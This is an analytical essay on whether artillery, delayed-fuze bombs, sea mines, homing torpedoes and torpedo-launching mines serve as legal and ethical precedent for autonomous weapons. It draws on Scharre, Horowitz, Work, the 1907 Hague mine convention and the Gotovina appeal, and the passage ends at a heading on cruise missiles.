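# Time lags in cruise missiles, artillery and fire-and-forget weapons as precedent for autonomous weapons

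## The argument from older weapons and the terms it uses

The argument from precedent is that autonomous weapons are acceptable, or need no special rule, because armed forces have long used weapons that take effect minutes or hours after the last human decision, often with no way to stop them in the meantime. The usual examples are artillery shells, torpedoes, sea mines, cruise missiles and self-guiding missiles.

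The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy directive, counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. Since 2014 states have discussed these systems in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. Much of the discussion concerns "meaningful human control", a disputed standard for how much informed human decision the use of a weapon requires. Older weapons are relevant because any proposed standard can be tested by asking whether the torpedoes and missiles already in service would meet it.

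### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Armed forces have long used weapons that act well after the last human decision and that nobody can recall, and states have accepted those weapons.
2. A weapon that selects its own targets differs from them only in degree.
3. Like cases deserve like treatment.
4. Therefore autonomous weapons are acceptable, or at least need no special rule.

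Horowitz and Scharre (2015) make the historical claim in premise 1 in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, in reply to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of experts. In 2014 the group wanted every commander to have a full view of the target area and a quick means of aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre argue that people have used projectiles they could not call off in flight since they first threw rocks at each other, and that commanders have fired without a perfect live view of the target since at least the catapult. Only some modern weapons let a commander abort or redirect a shot after launch. Robert Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defence, uses a shorter and more technical history in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. He covers eight decades of American weapons that carry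 out part of an attack by themselves, beginning with a homing torpedo in 1943.

The premise is that armed forces used these weapons and that states accepted them. Evidence of use is easy to find, but the claim of acceptance needs more care, because a government can accept a weapon only against some targets or only in places where few civilians go.

An attack consists of many tasks. Scharre's *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* lists many of them: finding and tracking possible targets, identifying them, aiming, selecting the one to attack, deciding the order, timing the shot, homing in and detonating. Machines took over several of these tasks decades ago. Premise 2 is that handing over selection as well is another step of the same sort. Critics answer that it is a different sort of step, and Scharre himself, who helped write the Pentagon's policy, singles out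 selection as the task that deserves attention.

Premise 3 is a principle of consistency, but it does not specify which similarities count. It also allows the argument to be reversed, so that someone who accepts premises 2 and 3 but finds autonomous weapons unacceptable has to condemn the older weapons too, which few governments would do. Horowitz and Scharre make a version of this argument when they write that a definition of meaningful human control is unlikely to be adopted if it rules out weapons that armed forces now use without controversy.

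The conclusion has a stronger and a weaker form. The stronger is that autonomous weapons are acceptable, and the weaker is that they need no special rule because the existing law of war can deal with them. A person can hold the weaker view without the stronger, since existing law might still forbid many uses of these weapons.

### Four gaps that "lag" runs together

Strictly, a weapon's time lag is the time between the last human decision about an attack and the weapon's effect. In debate, the term tends to be used more broadly. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) says that autonomy puts more distance "in time, space and understanding" between a decision to use force and its consequences, and that the user of an autonomous weapon neither knows nor chooses the specific target, timing or location of the strike. Such descriptions combine four separate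 gaps, and a weapon can have any one of them without the other three.

Time before effect is the simplest kind of gap. For example, a crew might choose a bridge as a target and fire a missile that takes ten minutes to reach it. Through a camera in the missile's nose and a radio link, the crew can see who is on the bridge and can still steer the missile into a field. The only gap is the ten minutes between the order to fire and the explosion.

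A thrown rock illustrates the inability to recall a weapon. The thrower chooses the victim and can see him, and the rock lands within a second or two, but the thrower can't call it back after releasing it.

An attacker may not know what is now at the target even when the weapon acts without delay. A soldier in a bunker presses a switch and blows up a bridge that is out of sight, using a charge that engineers wired days before. A person chose the bridge, and the explosion follows at once, so there is no time in which anyone could want to recall it. However, the soldier does not know whether a lorry or a school bus is crossing.

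The remaining gap arises when people leave the choice of target to the weapon. The clearest cases are defensive. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships. When more missiles come in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that picks them out and shoots at them. The lag may be only seconds, and the operator can watch the raid live and switch the system off, but no person has chosen which missile to hit. Scharre warns that operators supervising a weapon in this way may learn of a malfunction only after it has fired at the wrong thing. Horowitz and Scharre recall that in 2003 the US Patriot air defence system mistakenly shot down two coalition aircraft over Iraq and killed their pilots.

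Although the four gaps can occur separately, in the field one often leads to another. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks, which aerial reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Because of the delay, the brigade no longer knows what is where. If the drones may then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the brigade's ignorance leaves the choice of targets to the drones.

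### How far a target can move

How much ignorance a delay produces depends on how fast things move. Suppose an observer last saw a target at a known point, and its top speed is v. After a time T it can have gone no further than

r = v × T

in any direction, so it must be somewhere inside a circle of radius r around that point. The area of the circle is πr², or πv²T², which means that twice the lag gives twice the radius and four times the area to search. Work describes an American anti-ship missile of the 1980s that put this reasoning into practice. If it found no ship at the end of its outward flight, it began a search of the area that the ship could have reached at maximum speed since the launch.

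The formula gives an upper limit. Roads, coastlines and the target's activities usually confine the target to part of the circle. But T has to start at the last observation, which may be earlier than the last decision. If a report was already old when the commander acted on it, T includes the report's age as well as the weapon's flight time.

For a bridge or a bunker, v is zero, so r is zero and the target stays in the same place however long the delay. But people nearby can move, and anyone whose distance from the bridge at the last look was less than their own v × T could be on it when the missile arrives.

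### One missile shot

A single imagined shot, like those Scharre uses to explain how pilots fight at long range, illustrates most of the technical terms. A fighter pilot has a contact on her radar that is much too far away to see. Her computer shows its height and speed, and whether it answers the coded radio signal that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. From this and what she knows of the wider situation, she decides that she should attack this aircraft. That decision is target selection, which means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack.

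A homing munition steers itself to its target using a seeker, a sensor that detects the target and guides the munition towards it. If the munition is also fire-and-forget, it needs no further guidance from the operator after launch. Scharre takes this to mean that the operator cannot recall it. The two properties usually go together, though an engineer could build a munition that needs no further guidance and still obeys an order to abort.

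With lock-on before launch, the missile receives data on the aircraft the pilot has chosen before it leaves the wing. With lock-on after launch, it leaves without that data, flies to a point in the sky, switches on its seeker and attacks whatever it finds there that fits its settings. The area in which the seeker can find a target once it switches on is called the acquisition basket. The missile cannot distinguish the intended aircraft from another that fits the same settings. The pilot therefore has to choose when and in what direction to fire so that only the intended aircraft will be in the basket.

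Scharre writes that the pilot "ensures" this by her tactics, while the Department of Defense directive calls for tactics that "maximize the probability" that the basket holds only the targets an operator has selected. The directive's weaker wording is more accurate, because other aircraft keep moving while the missile is in the air. When r in the formula is small compared with the basket, the target will still be inside when the seeker switches on. When r is larger than the basket, the attacker needs a faster missile, updated information during the flight or a wider search, and a wider search brings more objects that nobody chose within the seeker's reach.

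Suppose the contact turns out to be four aircraft flying together. The pilot may fire several missiles at the group without choosing which aircraft each one hits. In the directive's terms, she has selected a specific target group, a discrete set such as a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks. A target class is a type of object, such as any aircraft of a certain model, wherever it appears, and the directive states that a type does not count as a specific target group. The pilot who attacks the group knows of these four aircraft and has judged them, while someone who sends a weapon against a class has judged only a description and may not learn which objects fit it until the weapon has struck.

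### What the law asks of the person who fires

Three principles of the law of armed conflict apply to every weapon, old or new. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and direct attacks only at combatants. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions in attack are the practical steps attackers must take to keep civilian casualties down, which can include recalling a weapon if it allows this. These duties fall on people, and Work writes in his proposed principles that the law does not allow weapons to make legal determinations. The person who fires has to judge, from what is known at the time, what the situation will be when the weapon takes effect. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the user of an autonomous weapon needs enough control to be reasonably certain of its effects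 and to limit them as the law requires. A long lag does not by itself breach any of the three principles, but it makes the firer's judgement harder, much more so if the target or the civilians around it can move.

### Six questions for each weapon

Whether the older weapons support the argument depends on details that the phrase "weapons with a time lag" leaves out. Two weapons may both fly for half an hour, one towards a building that an officer picked from a photograph and the other towards a stretch of sea where it will look for a ship. How much the person chose and how much was left to the weapon bear on premise 2, the claim that old and new weapons differ only in degree. A weapon's limits and failures bear on premise 1, because they show on what terms states accepted it and how well those terms held. The imagined shot at a flight of aircraft, with lock-on after launch, serves as a first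 test case.

| Question | The air-to-air shot |
|---|---|
| What did the person choose? | One particular flight of aircraft |
| How long was the lag? | The flight time of the missile |
| Was recall possible? | No |
| What did the weapon settle? | Its path, and which aircraft in the basket to hit |
| What limits applied? | Tactics meant to keep other aircraft out of the basket |
| What failed, or could fail? | An airliner or a friendly aircraft could enter the basket during the flight |

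## Artillery fired at targets the gunners cannot see

Artillery crews usually shoot at targets they cannot see, which may be behind a hill or tens of kilometres away. Soldiers call this indirect fire. Like the missile in the air-to-air example, a shell takes time to arrive and nobody can recall it. But apart from a few specialised types that carry sensors, shells have no seeker, so artillery is a good test of how well time lag alone supports the argument from precedent.

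### From the report to the impact

A fire mission starts when someone finds a target and reports where it is. The report may come from a forward observer, a soldier posted where he can see the target, or from a sensor such as a radar that traces enemy shells back to their gun. The report goes to a fire direction centre, which works out the direction and elevation at which the gun must fire. The calculation uses the positions and heights of the gun and target, the speed at which that particular gun fires its shells, and the latest weather report (Lim, 2016, *Predicting the Accuracy of Unguided Artillery Projectiles*). The centre uses these to correct a firing table, which gives the elevation for each range under standard conditions. The crew then aims, loads and fires, after which only gravity, the air and the shell's spin affect its path.

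Errors can arise before anyone loads the gun, when the target is being located. In a U.S. Marine Corps gunnery table, the assumed error in the target's location is zero for a forward observer with a laser, 75 metres for a radar that locates enemy guns, and 250 metres for a forward observer without a laser.

### How far a person walks during the flight

The M777, a towed howitzer, can fire up to 40 kilometres, according to the Government of Canada's *M777 Howitzer*. In *Analysis of the 155 mm ERFB/BB Projectile Trajectory*, Balon and Komenda computed flight times for a Slovak howitzer of the same calibre, using a model they fitted to test firings. The last column below multiplies some of their times by an ordinary walking pace, 1.4 metres per second, to give the distance a person could walk while the shell is in the air.

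| Range | Charge and arc | Flight time | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.0 km | Smaller charge, at its maximum range | 75.7 s | 106 m |
| 30.4 km | Long-range charge, low arc | 70.0 s | 98 m |
| 31.5 km | Long-range charge, steep arc | 130.2 s | 182 m |
| 33.3 km | Long-range charge, low arc | 81.7 s | 114 m |
| 38.5 km | Long-range charge, at its maximum range | 112.4 s | 157 m |

The lag depends on the firing angle as well as the distance. At a little over 30 kilometres, a shell fired in a steep arc takes nearly twice as long to reach the target as one fired in a low arc.

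During a shell's 75-second flight, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 105 metres. In that time, someone can walk from the aim point to a spot 105 metres away, or from that spot to the aim point. When the shell lands, the walker must be within a circle of radius r = v × T around their starting point, an area of about three and a half hectares.

The shell's own inaccuracy is about the same size. Lim modelled an unguided shell fired at a target 15 kilometres away, a flight of 44 seconds, and found that half of such shells would land within 96 metres of the target. At 25 kilometres, unguided shells land anywhere within a 200-metre circle, according to *Artillery* (2009) on the popular military site StrategyPage. A shell that lands dozens of metres from a person can still cause injuries, according to 19FortyFive, another popular site. A walk of 105 metres would therefore take someone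 clear of most of the danger from a shell that landed exactly where it was aimed, but because real shells miss, it might just as easily take him towards the burst.

Guidance reduces the scatter but does not correct for the target's movement. According to StrategyPage, the satellite-guided Excalibur shell lands within a ten-metre circle. But Excalibur steers to a set of coordinates, and a person who has walked away would still be 105 metres from them. A lorry driving at 10 metres per second would be 750 metres away, many times the scatter of even an unguided shell.

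If nobody is watching the target when the gun fires, the age of the last report on the target's position adds to T. According to StrategyPage, an M777 crew can be ready to fire in just under three minutes. If the crew starts setting up when the report arrives and nobody looks again, a person on foot can walk about 360 metres during the three minutes of setup and a 75-second shell flight.

The M777 howitzer can fire four rounds a minute for short periods. If each shell flies for 75 seconds, four more are already in the air when the first one lands, and an observer who sees the first hit the wrong building cannot stop them.

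### A place and whatever is in it

A person chooses where to fire the shell, and the shell's fuze determines only whether it bursts on impact or a moment later. The shell does not select a target, so if a tank has driven off and an ambulance has parked in the same spot, the shell still bursts there.

The place that gunners aim at can be very large. Lim describes the Paris Gun, which Germany built in the First World War to fire shells up to 120 kilometres. It was accurate enough only for targets the size of a city, and of the 367 shells its crews fired, 183 landed inside Paris. The German army had chosen its target only loosely, and the weapon had no means of narrowing that choice.

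Gunners know more about the target area when an observer is watching it. They can fire a shell or two, wait for his corrections and then fire the rest. Lim explains that this removes errors that shift all the shells in one direction, such as a wrong gun position, but not the scatter caused by small differences in propellant. The observer can also report that a bus has stopped beside the target, so that the crew holds its fire. But he may have to enter enemy territory to see the target, and the trial shots warn the people at the target, so the main fire no longer surprises them.

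Unobserved fire avoids both problems. The crew shoots at coordinates from a source such as a radar or an intercepted radio message, and nobody looks at the place before or during the attack. The drawback is that nobody can tell the crew to stop after the first shell.

### Bombs that exploded days later

Air forces in the Second World War used far longer lags. Bulletpicker, an online archive of ordnance documents, describes a British bomb fuze with a delay of 5 hours to six days. Celluloid discs in the fuze held back a spring-loaded striker. When a glass capsule above the discs broke, it released acetone, which slowly softened them until the striker came free. American long-delay fuzes worked in a similar way. According to Smithsonian Magazine, US guidelines recommended them for no more than 10 per cent of the bombs in an attack, but for reasons nobody has established, nearly every bomb that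 American aircraft dropped on Oranienburg, a town near Berlin, on 15 March 1945 had one.

These bombs did not select targets either. The aircrew chose where to drop them, and the armourers chose the delay within the limits of the chemical timers. Nobody could know who would be nearby several days later. That uncertainty was often the purpose. According to National Geographic (2013), Allied forces set the timers to kill firefighters and clean-up workers and so delay repairs. Many wartime bombs did not explode, and in 2013 consultants in Germany were still searching old aerial photographs for signs of them.

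Shells and delayed bombs support the part of premise 1 about use, because militaries have long used weapons that take effect after a delay and cannot be recalled. The bombs are weaker evidence that states accepted such lags. Air forces timed them to kill rescuers during a total war, and we can infer little from that about what governments would defend in peacetime.

Neither weapon supports premise 2, the claim that selecting targets is only a further step of the same sort. No machine picks a target between the observer's report and the explosion, so artillery does not show how well machines choose targets or whether people should let them. A munition able to tell a tank from a bus may be an improvement on a shell that cannot, as a supporter of autonomous weapons might argue. But that is an argument about results, and it needs evidence of how reliably the munition can tell them apart, which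 the long use of artillery does not supply.

### The 200-metre standard in the Gotovina case

When a shell lands in the wrong place, someone has to decide whether the weapon missed or the commander aimed there. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) faced this question in the case of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general. On 2 August 1995 he ordered his forces to shell the towns of Knin, Benkovac, Gračac and Obrovac as part of an offensive in the Krajina, a region with a large Serb population. Prosecutors said the shelling was indiscriminate and part of a criminal plan to drive out Serb civilians. tportal's *Gotovina defence* (2012) reports that the trial chamber convicted him and sentenced him to 24 years in prison.

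The trial judges judged what the gunners had aimed at by where the shells landed. They inferred that a shell landing within 200 metres of a target they considered legitimate had been aimed at that target, and they counted any impact further away as a sign of an indiscriminate attack. The impacts that counted against Gotovina included some near the cemetery and the UN compound in Knin and near a health clinic in Obrovac.

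The appeals judgment of the ICTY (2012) sets out the evidence behind this rule. The guns firing on Knin stood 25 to 27 kilometres away, and rocket launchers stood 18 to 20 kilometres away. Three witnesses had spoken about accuracy:

- Harry Konings, a Dutch artillery expert, discussed a comparable gun at only 14.5 kilometres. Causes inside the gun could shift an impact by up to 55 metres in range, and each outside factor, such as wind, could shift it by another 18 to 60 metres.
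- Marko Rajčić, the Croatian artillery chief who had helped carry out the order, gave an error of 70 to 75 metres in range for a gun at 26 kilometres.
- Andrew Leslie, a UN officer with long artillery experience, said that a first shot within 400 metres of the target would be acceptable.

None of them had proposed 200 metres. The trial judges did not explain how they reached the figure, and they applied it to all four towns, although the distances from the guns to the towns varied by as much as eight kilometres. According to the ICTY's announcement of the appeal judgment, the five appeal judges held unanimously that the trial chamber had erred in deriving the standard.

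In Lim's later model, the standard deviation in range for the shot at 15 kilometres is 122 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, as he assumes, about one shell in ten will land more than 200 metres too far or too short even if the gunners aim correctly. He modelled a different gun at a shorter range, so his result cannot replace the missing evidence about the Croatian guns, but it shows that a miss of over 200 metres need not mean that the gunners aimed elsewhere.

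The judges disagreed about what should follow from the error. Prosecutors argued that the wide spread of impacts across Knin was evidence enough, and that some shells had landed 700 to 800 metres from any legitimate target they could identify. Three of the five judges held that, without a reliable margin of error, they could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a legitimate target. They added that some gunners might have been firing at moving military vehicles in Knin. The time lag makes that possibility hard to check, because a lorry that drives on for a minute at 10 metres per second is 600 metres away when the shell lands. The majority acquitted Gotovina and his co-accused, Mladen Markač, on all counts, with Carmel Agius and Fausto Pocar dissenting.

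The defence had also relied on the overall numbers. According to tportal, it said that the trial judges themselves accepted about 95 per cent of at least 1,205 projectiles as aimed at military objectives, and that only 13 had landed more than 400 metres from one. However, according to SENSE, a news agency that followed the tribunal, the trial chamber had established exact points of impact for only a small share of the shells that fell on Knin, and a large number of those had hit civilian targets.

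Under the appeal judges' decision, an impact in the wrong place does not by itself prove that a commander chose that place. A court needs evidence of how far the weapon normally misses before it can draw that inference. The judges expressly took no position on whether using weapons with a particular range of error would be lawful, so the acquittal did not make 200 metres, 400 metres or any other distance a safe margin for commanders.

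Both sides nevertheless treated the shelling as something people might have to answer for. The defence argued that negligence, faulty weapons or ammunition, or unidentified military targets could also explain the distant impacts. Someone would still be at fault for negligence, but perhaps not for a faulty shell. The prosecution relied heavily on the wording of Gotovina's order, which it read as making the towns themselves targets. Horowitz and Scharre describe a harder case that worries critics of autonomous weapons, in which a weapon malfunctions and attacks targets its human controller never chose, and perhaps nobody is responsible. In an artillery case, investigators can at least start by checking what place the order to fire specified.

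## Torpedoes and mines that act after control has ended

A shell spends a minute or two in the air, but a sea mine can stay in the water for months before a ship sets it off. The crew that lays a contact mine, which explodes when a hull touches it, chooses where it goes but not which ship will strike it. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 both navies laid such mines, and some broke loose from their anchors and sank neutral ships, even after the fighting had ended. Governments responded with Hague Convention VIII. They signed it on 18 October 1907 and it came into force on 26 January 1910, according to the National Security Archive's *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907).

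### The one-hour limit of 1907

In the U.S. State Department's text, article 1 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless "one hour at most" after the crew that laid them loses control of them. It also forbids anchored mines that stay live after breaking loose, and torpedoes that do not become harmless "when they have missed their mark". A spent torpedo that floats with a live warhead is in effect a drifting mine.

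The one-hour limit restricts how far a mine can drift while it is still live. The formula r = v × T, which gave the distance a target can move during the lag, also gives the distance a weapon can drift. In a current of one knot, a mine that goes dead after an hour has travelled at most about 1.9 kilometres. If it stayed live for a day, it could be anywhere within 44 kilometres of its starting point, an area 576 times as large.

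The delegates were more lenient with anchored mines, for which Article 3 sets no fixed deadline. Belligerents promise only to do their utmost to make these mines harmless "within a limited time" and, if they stop watching them, to tell shipowners where the danger zone is as soon as military needs allow. A captain who has received the warning can steer round an anchored minefield, but nobody can warn him where a drifting mine will be.

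The convention is good evidence for premise 1, the claim that states have long accepted weapons of this kind. It permits navies to use a weapon that strikes after control has ended, that nobody can recall, and whose victim nobody has chosen. However, states accepted these mines reluctantly. According to the preamble, they regulated the mines because it was "impossible to forbid" them as things stood. The treaty was also provisional. Its first term was seven years, and the parties promised to reopen the subject before that term ended.

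The limits in the 1907 Hague convention on naval mines also had gaps. Article 2 forbids laying mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, so a navy could escape the ban by naming a second object. Under article 7, the convention applies only if every belligerent is a party, and it has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. It has had more influence through customary law, the rules that come from what states regularly do and regard as binding.

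The San Remo Manual, a guide to the law of naval warfare that experts completed in 1994, still requires torpedoes to become harmless, but at the end of their run rather than when they miss. The older wording fits a torpedo that runs straight at one ship, but by 1943 two navies had torpedoes that could pass one ship and turn towards another.

### Torpedoes that steer by sound

The German T5 and American Mark 24 torpedoes steered towards the noise of a vessel's propellers. Each carried several hydrophones (underwater microphones) and a control system that turned it towards the side where the sound was louder.

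U-boats fired the T5 mainly at the warships escorting convoys. It ran at 24 knots for up to 5.7 kilometres, a run of nearly eight minutes. A T5 took four minutes to cover three kilometres, and in that time an escort steaming at 15 knots could travel almost 1.9 kilometres. The torpedo's hydrophones could reliably detect such a ship only within about 450 metres, so the U-boat commander still had to choose a ship and aim where he expected it to be. The seeker corrected his error over the last few hundred metres.

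The T5 torpedo ran for 400 metres before it began to home on sound. This took about half a minute and carried it clear of the U-boat that had fired it. The delay was necessary because the U-boat's propellers were the nearest at launch, and the seeker could not distinguish German propellers from British ones.

Work begins his history of American weapons with the Mark 24, a homing torpedo from 1943. The US Navy called it a mine to keep its workings secret. An aircraft dropped it near a submarine that had dived, and it circled at a set depth until its hydrophones picked up a loud enough sound at 24 kilohertz. It then steered towards the source. At 12 knots it could catch a submerged U-boat but not a surfaced one, and it could search for about ten minutes.

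To protect surface ships, the designers made the Mark 24 resume circling whenever it rose above a depth of 12 metres. This was a crude test of identity, because anything deeper with a turning propeller was almost certainly a submarine. It did not protect friendly submarines, so the aircrew had to be sure that none was near.

Allied aircraft launched 204 of these torpedoes against submarines, sinking 37 and damaging 18. That is a sinking rate of about 18 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for depth charges dropped from aircraft, which explode at a set depth whether or not a submarine is there. This comparison provides some of the evidence about results that is missing from the history of artillery. The seeker roughly doubled the success rate of attacks, but it did so in the open ocean, where few other things sounded like a submerged submarine.

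U-boat commanders who fired the T5 knew much less about what they had hit. In the torpedo's first large battle, against two North Atlantic convoys in September 1943, they reported sinking 12 escorts but had sunk three. By the end of that month Allied escorts were towing noise-makers louder than their propellers, and a T5 that followed one would circle it until the torpedo's battery ran down. U-boats fired about 650 T5s in combat and sank 77 ships with them.

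Scharre has compared a homing munition to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect" and used the term "limited autonomy" for it (quoted in Lipton, 2023, *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms*). The comparison suits both torpedoes, because a person chose the target but the torpedo could still hit another ship. A T5 fired at an escort might turn towards a merchant ship with louder propellers. In a wartime convoy the U-boat commander would have been glad to sink either, so the mistake mattered little to him, but it would have been far more serious among neutral ships.

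### Submarines hit by their own torpedoes

The initial run did not always protect the firing submarine. U-862 had to crash-dive to avoid one of its own torpedoes, which had turned back. Crews protected themselves by making their boat as unlike a target as they could. *The Fate of the U-869 Reexamined, Part III* (Chatterton, Kohler and Yurga, 2009) quotes a German order of January 1944 that told crews to dive to 30 metres "as quickly as possible" after firing an acoustic torpedo from the bow. Other accounts give the depth as 60 metres and add that the boat had to go completely silent.

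There is much less evidence that a T5 ever sank the boat that fired it. U-972 disappeared in the North Atlantic in the winter of 1943–44, and a hit by its own torpedo is only one suggested cause. Historians long attributed the loss of U-377 to a T5, partly because German stations had picked up garbled, unsigned distress messages at about the right time. More recent research points instead to depth charges from two British warships.

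The best physical evidence comes from U-869, a wreck off New Jersey that Chatterton and his fellow divers explored from 1991. The official American history credits the sinking to two escorts that dropped depth charges there on 11 February 1945. Chatterton and colleagues argue that the boat was already on the bottom. The escorts' captains thought so at the time, and their attack brought up only a little oil. The divers found a dent near the stern of the kind that depth charges make, but an explosion had also blown the control room open almost from end to end, and they attribute that explosion to a T5 torpedo.

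Explosives experts told the divers that the outward-bent steel around the control room meant an explosion inside the hull, which is awkward for their theory. To explain it, the divers have to suppose that the shape of the T5's warhead drove the blast through the hull before it spread. They accept that their case is not certain enough to rewrite the history. A British naval expert hinted to them that his office knew of five boats hit by their own torpedoes, but such cases are very hard to confirm without survivors or wreckage.

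American submarines had a different kind of accident, in which their own torpedoes circled back at them, and some survivors were able to describe it. On 25 October 1944 USS Tang fired its last torpedo at a damaged transport off China. The torpedo, an electric model without a seeker, broke the surface, curved left and kept turning. Tang tried to evade it at emergency power, but the torpedo struck the submarine's stern about 20 seconds after firing, and 78 men died. USS Tullibee had been lost the same way that March, with one survivor. Chatterton and colleagues list ten more American submarines whose torpedoes circled back without sinking them. One was USS Sargo, whose crew had forgotten to install the gyroscope that keeps a torpedo on course.

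The divers also use "circular run" for the suspected T5 losses, but a circular run and a homing error have different causes. In a circular run, the steering fails and the torpedo turns back whether or not any vessel is nearby. A homing error can happen when every part is working, because the seeker is following the propeller of the wrong vessel. Tang's circular run therefore provides little evidence about letting machines find targets. Homing errors are more relevant because the weapon attacks something that fits its settings but that the person who fired it never meant to hit.

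### Control by wire

After the war, navies regained some control by connecting the torpedo to the submarine with a thin wire, which both unreel as they move. The crew can follow the target with the submarine's large sonar, which detects sound from much further away than a torpedo's smaller sonar, and send steering orders down the wire. If the target turns out to be the wrong ship, they can steer the torpedo away or shut it down. The American Mark 48, in service since 1972, works this way, and later versions also send back what their own sonar detects.

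The wire lets the crew recall the torpedo but does not shorten its travel time. The submarine has to limit its speed and turns while the wire is out. If the wire breaks, the torpedo continues with its own seeker, and the crew can no longer recall it.

Scharre argues that armed forces generally prefer weapons that stay in contact with a person for practical reasons: a link makes the weapon less likely to hit friendly forces or civilians, or to miss and waste an expensive munition. The history of the torpedo mostly supports this. Navies used torpedoes they could not recall when no other kind existed, and bought wire-guided ones when engineers offered them. This makes it less likely that they had thought recall unimportant. But aircraft still drop homing torpedoes with no wire, so navies continue to accept the lack of recall where a cable would be impractical.

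### Mines that release a torpedo

An encapsulated torpedo mine combines the long wait of a mine with the reach of a homing torpedo. The American version, CAPTOR, entered service in 1979. It was moored in deep water, where its acoustic sensors detected submarines and filtered out surface ships. When they detected a submarine, the capsule opened and released a homing torpedo to pursue it. The PMK-2 works the same way. Scharre reported in 2014 that the United States had retired CAPTOR, but that Russia and China had the PMK-2 in service.

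Scharre counts torpedo-launching mines as weapons that select their own targets. The mine releases a torpedo that tracks whatever vessel is nearby, rather than exploding where it lies, and no person has chosen that vessel. He named one such mine, the PMK-2, and the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for radars, as the only two fully autonomous weapons then in existence.

His classification depends on what people knew when they made their last decision, so the same hardware can fall into either category. The CAPTOR mine held a Mark 46 torpedo, which helicopters also dropped on submarines their crews had tracked. When a helicopter drops the torpedo, a person has selected one submarine and the lag is a few minutes. Inside the mine, it may wait for months, and the people who laid the mine have chosen only a stretch of sea and a target class.

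The torpedo's reach also enlarges the area that an encapsulated mine endangers. Suppose that a contact mine can sink a ship whose centre passes within 10 metres, and that an encapsulated mine can detect and catch a vessel a kilometre away. The contact mine then endangers about 314 square metres of sea and the encapsulated mine about 3.1 square kilometres, 10,000 times as much. A small error in deciding where to lay the encapsulated mine, or in what its sensors accept as a submarine, therefore puts many more vessels at risk.

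Of all torpedoes and sea mines, these mines are the closest to autonomous weapons, and they stayed in service for decades with little public protest. That supports the argument from precedent more directly than anything in the history of artillery. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because few navies had these mines, CAPTOR attacked only submarines, and hardly any civilians travel in submarines. No navy is known to have sunk anything with one in war, so there is little evidence of how well they would have selected targets.

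### The landmine ban and the withdrawals

For most of the twentieth century, armies treated anti-personnel landmines as ordinary equipment and laid them by the tens of millions. A buried mine explodes under whoever steps on it, sometimes long after the war is over. By the 1990s most of the victims were civilians, many of them farmers and children in countries at peace.

Governments first tried time limits like the one-hour rule of 1907. Under a protocol that the CCW states agreed in 1996, at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. A back-up device must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Mines laid by hand may last longer if the army fences, marks and watches the area.

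Campaigners and many governments thought this inadequate, and in 1997 they agreed a treaty that forbids states to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states joined, though the United States, Russia and China never did. The treaty covers mines designed to explode when a person comes near or touches them. It does not cover mines designed for vehicles or mines that a watching soldier sets off, however long they have been in the ground. The ban therefore depends on who triggers the explosion and whether the intended victim is a person, not on the length of the lag.

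In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty, and Finland announced the same plan in April. The withdrawals, the first by any state, took effect for the three Baltic states on 27 December 2025, for Finland on 10 January 2026 and for Poland on 20 February 2026. The governments argued that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown, that Russia had never accepted the ban, and that their forces needed freedom to use any effective means of defending their borders. Lithuania had already left the treaty on cluster munitions in March 2025. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the landmine treaty and argued that the stigma against mines was worth preserving.

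The treaty does not let a state at war leave until the war has ended, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations instead. The treaty makes no provision for suspension.

The governments argued for leaving because they had changed their estimate of the danger from Russia, and a risk to civilians that they had refused to run in peacetime now seemed worth running. They did not claim that mines had become better at distinguishing a soldier from a child. States can therefore withdraw their acceptance of a weapon and later restore it, so Premise 1 has to specify which states accepted a weapon, when, and under what threat. Critics of autonomous weapons face the same difficulty, since a ban won in peacetime may not survive a growing threat. This does not settle whether acceptance justifies anything while it lasts.

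### Scharre's reply on mines

Mines are the most familiar weapons that strike without anyone having chosen the victim, so the landmine ban seems to weaken the argument from precedent. Scharre thinks debates about autonomous weapons are right to leave mines out. He agrees that no person is involved when a mine detonates, but argues that mines are "extremely simple devices, and therefore predictable", and that their location is known because a person places them. On this view, people control a mine by deciding where it goes, and it has very little freedom to do anything unexpected afterwards. He makes an exception for encapsulated torpedo mines because they have more freedom.

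The mechanism of a mine is simple, since enough weight on the plate will set off the charge, but nobody can predict who will set it off, and in the years after a war it has often been a civilian. An army that keeps a map can avoid its own minefield, while a family returning to its farm ten years later may have no access to a map, or none may exist. The Hague delegates had recognised this problem at sea, which is why article 3 required warnings to shipowners.

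Scharre's distinction also limits how supporters of autonomous weapons can use mines as a precedent. If mines are too simple and too fixed in place for the 1997 ban to count against autonomous weapons, then supporters cannot cite the long use of mines before the ban either. That would leave them with the encapsulated torpedo mine, which few navies owned and which has almost no record in war.

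## Cruise missiles against fixed targets on land

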